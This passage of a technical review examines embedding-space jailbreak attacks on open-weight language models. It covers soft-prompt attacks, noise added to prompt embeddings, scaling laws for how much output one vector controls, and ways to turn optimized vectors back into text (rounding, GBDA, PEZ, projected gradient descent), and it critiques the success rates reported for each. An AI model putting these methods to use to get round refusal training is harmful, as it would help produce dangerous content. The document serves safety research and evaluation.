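The attack software may also have supplied the opening of the model's reply. According to the paper's appendix, the model generated 100 tokens "following the instruction, adversarial embedding, and target of the attack". Read literally, this means that the software inserted the target string and the model only had to continue it, but it could also mean that the model produced the target string itself and then generated another 100 tokens. Anyone who runs a chat model on their own computer can write the first words of its reply without optimizing anything, and this alone makes the model more likely to comply. If the software did supply the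 opening, the optimized vectors account for only part of the attack's success. A control with the same opening and no optimized vectors would show how much the vectors contributed, but Schwinn and colleagues do not report one.

The figure of 1.2 seconds is probably the time until the attack first worked. It can hardly cover a complete run, because the attacks on the circuit-breaker models took only 1.3 and 1.4 seconds despite having ten times as many steps as the others. Schwinn and colleagues report that an individual attack needed nine steps on average to get an affirmative response. If nine steps take 1.2 seconds, 200 steps take about 27 seconds, and the model also has to write 20 replies. A complete run would then be several times faster than the quickest text attack, rather than more than a hundred times faster.

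There is also some doubt about which Mistral model they attacked. Their model list links to Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model without refusal training, but the HarmBench scores are for an instruction-tuned version. If the link is correct, the 100 percent result for Mistral shows little about refusal training.

None of these problems affects the basic finding for Llama 2. The model refused every plain request, but under attack it answered each one at least once with a reply the judge considered harmful. The embedding-space attack's advantage over text attacks is less certain. The adaptive text attack also reached a 100 percent success rate on all three models where the researchers ran it, so these models' refusals were already unreliable against text. The embedding-space attack was faster and did not need a new template for each model.

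### Whether the replies made sense

In the 2023 experiments, the model sometimes produced the target string and then repeated the same phrase over and over. Schwinn and colleagues therefore checked in 2024 whether the replies were still coherent, first by measuring their *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1…x_{i−1}))

Here x_1…x_n are the tokens of the reply and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each one. If the model assigns every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Random strings of words have a very high perplexity, and ordinary text has a much lower one.

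Schwinn and colleagues found that, for every model they tested, replies under attack had lower perplexity than replies without an attack, and concluded that the attack does not reduce text quality. Some of their values are below 1, which is impossible with the formula above, so they probably reported the logarithm of the perplexity. Taking the logarithm would not change which replies have the higher values.

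The larger problem is that low perplexity means predictable text, and a reply that repeats one phrase is very predictable. Perplexity can rule out random babble, but it would not catch the failure the group had seen in 2023. A count of repeated phrases, or a human reader, would have been a better check.

The second check measured toxicity. A classifier called toxic-bert scored each reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers tested whether the scores were generally higher under attack than without it. They were clearly higher for Llama 2. The difference for Mistral was smaller but still significant (p = 0.007, or about 0.03 after correction for four comparisons). Vicuna showed no significant difference (p = 0.73).

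The attack succeeded on every HarmBench request with Vicuna, so the model's toxicity result probably reflects toxic-bert's focus on explicit content. The preprint says that the classifier often missed subtler toxicity, and a politely worded guide to fraud may contain no offensive language. The toxicity scores therefore don't measure whether a reply was useful to someone planning a crime.

Schwinn and colleagues also report that universal attacks with a lower loss produced more toxic replies, which would make the target string a sensible thing to optimize for. But their chart shows the number of toxic replies in each range of loss values, not the share of replies in that range that were toxic. If most attacks ended with a low loss, most toxic replies would come from that range even if the loss made no difference.

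The paper includes three replies from Llama 2, sampled from those with low perplexity and high toxicity. All three are fluent, but in one the user asks about killing a neighbor and the model explains how to commit fraud. A judge that looked only at this reply would label it harmful, even though it does not answer the question.

Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the harmful replies were correct. They list this as a limitation and note that optimizing for an affirmative opening might make a model hallucinate more. For the standard requests, the HarmBench judge only checks whether a reply attempts what the user asked, so its scores don't show whether the replies were correct either.

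A model can comply with nearly every request and still be unable to provide what the user wanted. HarmBench has a separate set of copyright requests, which ask for the text of books or song lyrics and are scored by comparing the reply with the original. With Vicuna 7B, GCG succeeded on 90 percent of the standard requests but only 2 percent of the copyright requests. The true rate of useful answers to the standard requests could be far above 2 percent, because a small model may not have memorized the texts, and instructions can be useful without matching any original word for word.

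### Later tests on other models

By 2026 several groups had run similar attacks on other open-weight models, with mixed results. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports that unrestricted embedding-space attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods" of defense it compared. To see any difference between the defenses, the researchers had to restrict the attacker to a small part of each vector. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, each embedding has 3,584 numbers, and an attacker who controls 3.125 percent of them can change the same 112 numbers in every vector of the request.

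This confirms the 2024 result with a different attack, newer models and a different judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack may have had an easier task, though. Each request came with a target harmful response, and if that target went beyond the opening of a reply, the optimizer could have directly forced the model to produce some of the harmful text.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) came to a less alarming conclusion in *TamperBench*. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they describe the increase in harmfulness from an embedding attack as "comparatively mild" next to that from harmful fine-tuning. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Their embedding attack came from a later paper by Schwinn and Simon Geisler. For every attack and model, Hossain and colleagues searched over 40 settings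 and kept the most harmful result that did not lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth.

Different scoring probably explains part of the disagreement. Hossain and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the reply is. If a model complied with every request but gave vague answers worth 0.4 each, the attack success rate could be 100 percent while the average StrongREJECT score was only 0.4. If this happened, the embedding attack makes models comply more reliably than it makes them useful. But Hossain and colleagues also ran a different version of the attack, and cumulative scoring over many replies would have raised their numbers. A direct test would apply both kinds of scoring to the same replies.

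Universal attacks are harder to repeat. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) optimized universal soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight language models. The results were "curiously sensitive to randomness", and the prompts varied widely in effectiveness even on the model they were optimized on. The 91.6 percent on Llama 2 therefore looks less typical, although the later experiment used much longer soft prompts and placed them before the request instead of after it.

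In the same experiment, the researchers tested whether a soft prompt made for one model also works on another. They chose models whose embedding vectors had the same number of dimensions so that they could copy the prompts directly. The prompts seemed to have no effect on the other models. Schwinn and colleagues had expected this in 2023 because each model has its own embedding space. An attacker therefore needs the weights of the target model, or at least of a very closely related one.

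Evidence about large models is still limited. Hossain and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but only with fine-tuning. For the signed-gradient attack, the main evidence on models above 9 billion parameters is still the 2024 test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Schwinn and colleagues report a success rate for that test, but no running time or coherence check.

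## How much output one continuous vector can control

The soft-prompt attacks on chat models only had to produce the first few words of a reply. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many tokens of exact text an attacker can make a model output. He calls the attacked vectors activations, but in his detailed experiments he changed them directly after the embedding layer, so most other papers would call them input embeddings. His models had no refusal training, so the experiments measure general control over a model's output and include no jailbreaks.

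### Fort's experiment

Fort drew a short context of random tokens and a target string of t tokens. He added a perturbation only to the vectors of the first a tokens in the context. After up to 300 gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss of the target, he checked whether the model would continue the context with the target if it always chose its most probable token. The targets in the main experiments were random, so the model couldn't complete them from its own knowledge. He set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so in effect he could choose the attacked vectors freely.

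Short targets nearly always worked and long ones nearly always failed. Fort fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates and read off t_max, the target length at which success falls to 50 percent. It followed a simple scaling law:

t_max = κ f a / n

Here a is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker controls, and f is the fraction of the numbers in each vector that the attacker may change. n is the number of contexts, each with its own target, that the same perturbation must work for. The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled vector can determine. It differs between models and has to be measured experimentally.

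For Pythia-1.4B, κ is about 128. Suppose an attacker controls two vectors, may change half the numbers in each, and wants four contexts to continue with four different targets. The law gives 128 × 0.5 × 2 / 4 = 32 tokens per target.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector (d) | Attack multiplier (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33M | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Pythia | 70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
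| Pythia | 160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia | 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

One vector could thus fix more than 100 tokens in the two largest Pythia models and between 24 and 78 in the others. The last column gives the number of input bits the attacker needs for each bit of output:

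χ = d p / (κ log₂ V)

V is the vocabulary size, about 50,000 for all these models, and p is the number of bits used to store each number in the vector, here 16. For the smallest Pythia model, the vector occupies 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits and 24.2 output tokens of 15.6 bits each make 378 bits, so the ratio of vector bits to output bits is 21.7.

Fort expected χ to be the same for every model, which would make κ proportional to d. This is roughly true within the Pythia family. But Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B all have vectors of 2,048 numbers, and their values of κ differ by a factor of three, so κ must depend on more than d.

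The meaning of the 50 percent is also unclear. Fort defines success as getting the whole target right, but his charts plot the share of target tokens predicted correctly. If he fitted the curves to that share, the texts an attacker can dictate without error are shorter than κ implies. A later experiment suggests the figures are nevertheless about right. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, required 99 percent of tokens to be correct and allowed up to 5,000 steps. With strings of random English words, which are slightly easier than random tokens, one vector could control 139 tokens in Pythia-1.4B and 141 in Pythia-2.8B.

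An attacked vector can control output even when many tokens separate them. In the smallest Pythia model, Fort put up to 100 random tokens between the vector and the output without any visible loss of control, and with 2,000 tokens in between, one vector could still determine about eight output tokens. He points out that some systems insert vectors computed from images or retrieved documents directly into the prompt, which could let an attacker control vectors without controlling the rest of the input.

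### Swapping tokens instead

For comparison, Fort attacked the smallest Pythia model by replacing tokens. At each attacked position in order, he tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that gave the lowest loss. He had to replace about 12 tokens to force one output token and about 33 to force four. On average, he needed around eight input tokens per output token. A single continuous vector could fix 24 output tokens, which made the continuous attack about 200 times as strong per position.

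The token attack was stronger per bit of input. Choosing a token gives the attacker only 15.6 bits, so the token attack used about 8 input bits per output bit, while the continuous attack used about 22. Fort's theory implies that the two ratios should be equal. He considers a factor of 2.6 a good match, since the theory is simple and the input spaces differ in size by a factor of about 500. He made this comparison on only one very small model, and his token search could not revise an early choice after making later ones. A better search would presumably have increased the difference.

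### The dimension argument

Fort explains these results by extending an older argument about image classifiers. The argument's premise is that the attacker controls many continuous inputs. A typical image has about 150,000 numbers, and a single input vector in Llama 3 8B has 4,096.

The output an attack must force carries few bits. Choosing one of 1,000 image classes takes about 10 bits. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one token carries at most log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits, and a target string of ten tokens carries at most 170. The number needed is usually lower, because forcing a string to which the model already gives probability q takes only −log₂ q bits. An opening with a probability of 0.004, for example, takes about 8 bits.

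Fort infers from these premises that a solution usually exists. He pictures the space of input vectors as divided into regions, one for each possible output. If there are few regions and many dimensions, regions of all kinds border each other, and the attacker can reach the desired one from almost anywhere. If the outputs outnumber the dimensions, this is no longer guaranteed. But counting dimensions and outputs isn't enough to show that a solution usually exists, because a model whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, however many numbers the attacker controls.

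Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that a solution exists in a related case. The parts of a modern transformer block typically compute x + f(norm(x)), where norm rescales the vector x to a standard size. Because of the rescaling, f can add only a vector of limited length M, while x itself can have any length. To obtain a given output y, the attacker needs an x that satisfies

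x = y − f(norm(x))

The right-hand side lies within M of y, so it maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this continuous map leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the required x. The same reasoning applies to sequences of vectors and to stacks of many blocks, so every output has some input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this by getting GPT-2 to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which it could not have seen in training.

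The theorem lets the attacker choose one vector freely for every output position, so it doesn't explain how one vector can determine 100 tokens. It also doesn't directly cover ordinary text generation, in which the model's own tokens become part of the input.

The last premise is that gradient-based optimization can find the solution. Jiang and Haghtalab note that proving an input exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it with a feasible amount of computation. The support here is experimental. When Kuratov and colleagues optimized vectors for the same 64-token text from different random starting points, the resulting vectors pointed in very different directions. There are evidently many separate solutions, and the optimizer has to find only one of them.

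Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) later developed the argument for classifiers in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They propose that the inputs a network confidently assigns to a class, such as "cat", fill so many dimensions that any input lies very close to every class. This claim is stronger than the one Fort tested on language models. He allowed perturbations of any size, so he measured only whether a solution could be found, not whether it was nearby.

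### Storage and usable control

In Llama 3 8B, one vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits of storage. At 17 bits per token, that would be enough to specify about 3,860 tokens. But many slightly different vectors lead to the same output, so much of that storage gives an attacker no extra control.

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much of this storage is usable in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same vocabulary and vector size. They optimized one vector to make the model reproduce a text, then calculated how many bits it cut from the text's total cross-entropy. The reduction was about 4,870 bits for passages from books, 4,770 for fan fiction published too recently to be in the training data, and 4,540 for random words, or about 7 percent of the storage. The number of reproduced tokens varied much more, with a maximum of 1,568 for books and 792 for random words, because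 the model can predict much of a book without help.

These token counts rely on *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, even if it got them wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can be misleading. On texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 99.96 percent with teacher forcing, but averaged 40 percent when it generated the text on its own. In failed runs, the first error was usually in the first or second token, and everything after it was wrong.

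Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the target one token at a time and continued only if the model got every token right. Under this stricter rule, one vector still made Llama 3.1 8B reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens of book text. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) had already shown that the same model could reproduce all 20 of their shorter, 1,000-character passages from one vector each, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reproduced only one of them.

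Tarasov and colleagues also found strong evidence that how much output a vector can control depends on more than its length. They removed the later layers of several models, which leaves the vector length unchanged, and repaired the remaining layers with a little training. Qwen3-8B could reproduce 774 tokens with all 36 layers, 625 with eight and 119 with one. But capacity did not always rise with depth. SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers and 335 with all 24.

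Vectors that make a model reproduce long texts also damage its other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues optimized a vector to reproduce the opening of each question in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, and placed it before the question. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62 to about 41 percent, even though the original text was still there. A jailbreak requires much less control because the target string is short. A vector's spare capacity matters more in tests for hidden knowledge, where it can be used to force the model to give a particular answer.

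### Why continuous attacks succeed more often than text attacks

Continuous attacks have a larger search space than text attacks, can follow exact gradients without choosing between separate tokens, and give the model inputs unlike any in its refusal training. Each of these differences could explain their higher success rates.

The best evidence for the role of the search space is Fort's experiment with the fraction f. When he let the attack change only an eighth, a quarter or half of the numbers in a vector, control fell roughly in proportion, although the attack still used gradients and still produced vectors that match no token. For jailbreaks, however, text may offer enough room already. A suffix of 20 tokens in Llama 3 8B can carry about 340 bits, twice the maximum for a ten-token target. Since the adaptive text attack succeeded on every HarmBench request with Llama 2, working texts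 existed for all of them, and GCG failed to find most. (The comparison is not perfect, since the adaptive attack also had a handwritten template.)

GCG's failures are easier to explain by the lack of exact gradients for token swaps. The best continuous solution may also not help find a good text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that replacing optimized vectors with the nearest real tokens usually moves them further than the attack can tolerate. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes the difficulty of automated text attacks to discrete tokens, but as a general observation rather than the result of a controlled comparison. Fort's comparison can't separate the effect of gradients from that of a larger space, because his continuous attack had both and his token attack had neither. Gradients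 are not always necessary, since adding unoptimized noise to a request's embeddings can also cause jailbreaks.

The success of noise fits the third explanation better. Refusal training normally uses text, so a model may not have learned to refuse a request whose vectors match no token. But unfamiliar inputs can't fully explain an attacker's control over output, because Fort obtained that control in models with no refusal training. He also found that tokens gave more control per bit than continuous vectors, and suggests this is because the models were trained on tokens.

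Tarasov and colleagues found that adding an optimized vector to the input cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, almost to zero, while a random vector, used as a control, hardly changed it. This suggests that an unfamiliar vector alone does not disable a model's knowledge. Refusals may be more fragile, and testing that requires putting unoptimized vectors into harmful requests and counting how often the model complies.

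## Random noise added to the request's own embeddings

Schwinn and colleagues appended new vectors and left the request intact. An attacker can also perturb the request's own embeddings, which usually gives them more numbers to adjust. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, a seven-token request has about 29,000, as many as seven appended vectors. But the changes may make the request unintelligible to the model.

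### Gradient steps on the request itself

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, published in April 2026, tests how serious this risk is. Its method, Prompt Embedding Optimization (PEO), minimizes

L(F(e′), y) + λ‖e′ − e‖²

Here e is the request's original embeddings and e′ is the changed embeddings. The first term is the usual loss on the target string. The second penalizes distance from the original, and λ sets its weight. The researchers then replaced each optimized vector with the real token closest to it in direction. This recovered the original text every time, so the perturbations were too small to turn any token into another.

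PEO makes up to four passes per request. If the reply to the first pass contains a refusal phrase, the attack restarts from the original embeddings with a longer target that includes the start of a structured answer, such as a heading or a numbered list.

The researchers compared PEO with the soft-prompt attack and two text attacks on four models. The text attacks were nanoGCG, a version of GCG that attacks one request at a time, and BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token and keeps several of the best candidates at each step. A reply counted as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 classified it as harmful. The table gives success rates in percent on AdvBench, the 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG.

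| Model | PEO | Soft prompt | nanoGCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 78.7 | 46.2 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 49.2 | 37.5 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 18.3 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.6 | 18.1 | 23.5 | 15.2 |

PEO also scored highest on every model across 320 HarmBench requests, at 38 to 50 percent compared with 17 to 39 percent for the soft-prompt attack.

These results don't show that perturbing in place is better than appending, because only PEO had extra passes with new targets. The paper reports PEO's first pass separately, but only by the older method of checking for refusal phrases. On AdvBench, the first pass succeeded on 48, 22, 19 and 62 percent of requests for the four models, in the order of the table. The soft-prompt attack scored 70, 41, 19 and 83 percent by the same check, so it was ahead on three models and tied on the other. However, the check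 overstates the soft-prompt attack's success. On Llama 3.2 3B, its score falls from 83 to 18 percent when the two judges score the replies.

The evidence on whether models still understand the request is better. Under PEO, about 19 percent of replies contained no refusal phrase but were ones that both judges rated harmless. Some were gibberish, and others were off topic, such as the list of baking ingredients Llama 2 gave when asked for bomb-making instructions. The figure for the soft-prompt attack was 33 percent, so changing the request's own embeddings did not produce more of these replies than appending vectors did.

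### The noise experiment

Dubey and colleagues (October 2026) did without gradients altogether. Their attack, Perturbed Embedding Vector (PEV), computes

e′ = e + z

where each entry of z is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The attacker adds the noise once, to the whole prompt, and the model then generates its reply as usual. If the reply is safe, the attacker draws new noise and tries again. This requires no target string and no access to the model's later layers. In principle, someone could therefore use it on a server that accepts input vectors, with only a copy of the embedding matrix.

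The experiment tested six models on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, which span ten categories, including malware, fraud and harassment. Each request received at least 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled each reply safe, unsafe or degenerate. Degenerate replies were nonsensical, unrelated to the request, or in another language without harmful content. The researchers then read every reply that Claude had labeled unsafe. An attack counted as successful on a request if any run produced an unsafe reply. The first three columns of numbers give success rates in percent.

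| Model | No attack | Soft prompt | Noise | Average noise runs to first success | Most noise runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 58 | 100 | 1.8 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 95 | 100 | 9.0 | 160 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 16 | 75 | 100 | 1.7 | 14 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 88 | 100 | 1.4 | 8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 70 | 100 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Mean | 48 | 81 | 100 | | |

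An improved version of GCG averaged 75 percent, and three attacks that change activations or weights averaged between 61 and 94 percent.

SmolLM3 and Mistral complied with nearly every request without any attack, so their perfect scores are almost no evidence that noise works. Excluding them makes the effect look larger, because the average score without an attack falls to 23 percent.

On Qwen2.5, seven requests each needed more than 20 runs. If noise had been limited to 20 runs like the other attacks, it would have scored 93 percent on this model, compared with 95 percent for the soft-prompt attack.

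The researchers also chose σ separately for each model by trying several values on a small sample of requests and keeping the one that produced the most unsafe replies. Because σ is a single number, it can't have been fitted very closely to the test requests. But the trial runs needed to find it do affect the claim that noise is the fastest attack, with a first success within a minute on every model. The paper counts the preparation time of competing attacks but describes PEV as needing no preprocessing.

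The paper used a generous definition of success, counting a reply as unsafe even if it provided only part of what the user wanted or repeated harmful content in a loop. Some of the requests are also mild. The paper lists eight cases in which only noise worked on a particular model, and seven of them are requests for medical treatment plans or a bot that recommends investments. The paper also says that no other attack could get any model to answer two much more serious requests, but this contradicts its own table, in which the soft-prompt attack succeeded on all 100 requests with SmolLM3.

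### Resampling without noise

A model that samples its tokens at random can refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B. Their judge found no harmful replies when the model generated one reply per request, but when it generated 100, the judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. Tests of embedding noise should therefore compare it with an equal number of attempts without noise.

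It isn't clear whether Dubey and colleagues made this comparison. Their table's caption says the baseline used 20 runs per request, but the text describes it as the model's "direct response". If the caption is right and the same scoring rule applied, 20 attempts without noise succeeded on only 8 percent of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, and noise accounts for nearly all of the rise to 100 percent.

That 8 percent is low for 20 attempts. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent 100 unmodified HarmBench requests to the same model. Plain resampling succeeded on 12 percent of requests with one reply each, 31 percent with ten, 44 percent with 100 and 61 percent with 1,000. At 20 replies the rate would be roughly 35 percent. The true rates were probably lower, because human raters agreed with only 54 to 59 percent of the judge's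 positive ratings in the samples they checked. Dubey and colleagues also excluded the least likely tokens when generating replies, which makes rare harmful replies even rarer. Even so, their 8 percent looks more like the rate for one reply per request.

Resampling alone can't explain the higher rate of unsafe replies, because noise also makes each reply more likely to be unsafe. The average number of runs needed for a first success gives an estimate of that chance. If every noisy run has the same chance p of success, the first success takes 1/p runs on average. On Llama 3.1 8B it took 1.8, so p would be about 56 percent. If some requests are harder than others, the average chance per run must be higher, because a few hard requests raise the average number of runs a lot. Noise therefore made single replies unsafe more than half the time, compared with at most 8 percent without it. The same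 calculation gives at least 58 percent for Phi-4-mini, compared with 16 percent without an attack, and at least 73 percent for GLM-4, compared with 56 percent.

For Qwen2.5 the calculation is inconclusive. An average of nine runs implies a success rate of at least 11 percent per run, while the rate without an attack is 13 percent. If that 13 percent describes single replies, the noise may have contributed little, since twenty independent replies with a 13 percent chance each would include at least one success 94 percent of the time. Plain resampling would do worse than this because real requests differ in difficulty, but a proper control is needed to show how much worse.

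### The soft-prompt attack's 58 percent

The soft-prompt attack succeeded on every request in the 2024 experiments but on 58 percent of requests with Llama 3.1 8B in the noise study. The newer model may be harder to attack, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the 2024 experiments also reached 100 percent on Llama 3 models, including one with an added defense.

A more likely cause is how each study used its 20 attempts. In the 2024 study, each reply came from a different set of vectors. Dubey and colleagues describe every attack except their own as a deterministic change and report that repeating it did not raise the success rate, so they probably generated all 20 replies from the same optimized vectors. The noise attack, by contrast, gets a new input on every run. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that a score over N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts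 really differ, and recommends counting the distinct replies. The 58 percent is also not far from the 68.5 percent that the soft-prompt attack achieved on Llama 2 when only one reply per request counted.

The scoring also differed, so Claude and a human reader may have rejected replies that HarmBench's classifier would have accepted. The 2024 software may have inserted the target string at the start of the reply.

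The soft-prompt attack in the noise study may also have worked badly. On Mistral it scored 70 percent, well below the 99 percent the model reached with no attack, which suggests that the appended vectors often ruined the reply. The attack also took longer than noise to produce its first success, whereas the 2024 paper reports little more than a second per request. Dubey and colleagues do not give the number of optimization steps or appended vectors, so it's hard to say what went wrong. Their comparison is weak evidence that noise beats a well-run soft-prompt attack.

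### How fragile refusals are

On Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 and Mistral, the noise was more than twice as long as the prompt's embeddings. Dubey and colleagues call it remarkable that the models could still follow the request. Part of the explanation is that random noise in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between an embedding and a copy with noise twice its length added, it is still about 1/√(1 + 2²), or 0.45. Between the noisy copy and an unrelated token's embedding, it would typically be below 0.02, so the original token is still easy to identify.

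As in the movie-review experiments, random noise barely moves the input along the gradient, here typically by about 3 percent of an embedding's length. Yet more than half of the noisy runs on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, so at this noise level an attacker evidently doesn't have to find a rare direction in which the model complies.

Refusal also seems more fragile than some other abilities. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added random noise to the activations of several open-weight models. Harmful output rose by up to 27 percent, while step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact. Deeper safety training gave no extra protection. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute similar failures to training that changes how a model replies without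 changing its internal representations enough.

An experiment by Beyer and colleagues suggests how noise might work. Instead of optimizing text suffixes toward a target string, they maximized the *entropy* of the reply's first token, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over many tokens. With 50 replies per request, this succeeded on 84 percent of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 46 percent for plain resampling and 79 percent for the usual target string. If a model almost always begins with a refusal, anything that disturbs the first token makes other openings more likely, and the model may then continue from one of them. Noise in the embeddings could have this effect, but Dubey and colleagues did not measure it.

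As the noise level σ increased, the share of unsafe replies rose to a peak and then fell, while more replies became degenerate. Beyer and colleagues found that sampling tokens more randomly also helped only up to a point, after which the replies became incoherent.

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reports that random changes to the characters of a request, with no optimization, also get past refusal training. Retraining can reduce this weakness. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, with shuffled letters and altered capitalization, and retraining cut the success rate from 98 to 14 percent on Llama 2 7B and from 82 to 12 percent on Gemma 2 2B. Those attacks changed only text, so a model retrained in this way might still be vulnerable to noise in its embeddings.

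## Turning an optimized vector back into text

An attacker cannot enter an optimized vector into a chatbot that accepts only text. To use an embedding-space attack there, the attacker has to replace each vector with a real token, which usually makes the attack much weaker. This loss of strength is called the *discretization gap*.

### Why rounding fails

The simplest way to turn an optimized vector into text is to replace it with the token whose embedding is closest. Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) tried this with the soft-prompt attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*. For each of 200 harmful requests, they optimized 20 appended vectors, rounded them to the nearest tokens and sent the resulting text to the model. On Llama 2 7B, this succeeded for 5 percent of the requests. Schwinn and colleagues had obtained a harmful reply to every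 request from the same model by using the vectors themselves. The true gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because Schwinn and colleagues gave the attack 20 chances per request, while Jacob Chacko and colleagues scored a single reply by stricter criteria.

Rounding can fail in two ways. If the optimized vectors stay close to where they started, rounding returns the starting text and undoes the attack, as happened every time in the Prompt Embedding Optimization experiment. If the vectors move far from all tokens, rounding shifts them a long way in a direction unrelated to the loss. Suppose tokens A and B have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the optimizer ends at (0.4, 0.8). The nearest token is A, at a distance of 0.89, which is almost as far as A is from B. The optimizer never evaluated the loss at A, so whether the attack still works after rounding is largely down to chance.

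Rounding also changes all 20 positions at once, so small errors add up. GCG, which swaps one token at a time, avoids this problem.

### Mixtures of tokens

A *relaxation* keeps the optimizer closer to real tokens. It replaces the one-hot vector t with any list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For example, 0.6 for "lock" and 0.4 for "door" gives a weighted average of the two tokens' embeddings. These numbers vary continuously, so the attacker can optimize them with gradients, then recover a token by picking the one with the largest number.

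Guo and colleagues introduced GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack, in 2021. It learns a score for every token at every position, adds random noise to the scores, and uses a softmax to turn them into a weighted mixture of tokens. The softmax temperature controls how even the mixture is. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the input is close to real text. But Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) that nothing pushes the underlying scores toward a single choice. Each random draw may put nearly all the weight on one token, while the next draw favors a different one.

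PEZ, the method from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen and colleagues, 2023), rounds each vector to the nearest real token before every pass through the model, so the optimizer always measures the loss of usable text. The drawback is that the text may stay the same for many small updates, until a vector moves closer to a different token.

Neither of these continuous methods worked well on early chat models. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, both failed to produce any exact target strings on Vicuna-7B. Schwinn and colleagues also cite *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which examined earlier attacks that had high success rates on BERT-style models but only trivial success against chat models.

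GBDA and PEZ did better in a recent comparison. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested both on Qwen2.5-14B with prompts from HarmBench. The prompts succeeded 11 percent of the time without optimization, 37 percent with GBDA and 30 percent with PEZ. The weak results of 2023 therefore reflect the target models and the scoring as well as the methods.

### Projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues drop GBDA's random sampling and optimize the mixtures directly. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), stores the attacked text as a matrix X with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the matrix has 640,000 entries. Each step begins with an ordinary gradient update:

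X ← X − αG

Here G is the gradient of the loss on the target string. The updated rows usually contain negative numbers and no longer add up to 1, so they don't describe mixtures anymore. The *simplex projection* replaces each row with the nearest valid mixture. It subtracts the same number ψ from every entry and sets anything below zero to zero:

p_i = max(s_i − ψ, 0), where ψ = (sum of the ρ largest entries − 1) / ρ

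The number ρ counts the entries that remain positive. For a vocabulary of three tokens and an updated row of (0.7, 0.5, −0.1), two entries remain positive, so ρ is 2, ψ is (1.2 − 1) / 2 = 0.1, and the projected row is (0.6, 0.4, 0). Removing the third token helps the attack because a row with few candidates is closer to a real token. On one request to Falcon 7B, the projections cut the number of candidates per position from about 65,000 to about 10.

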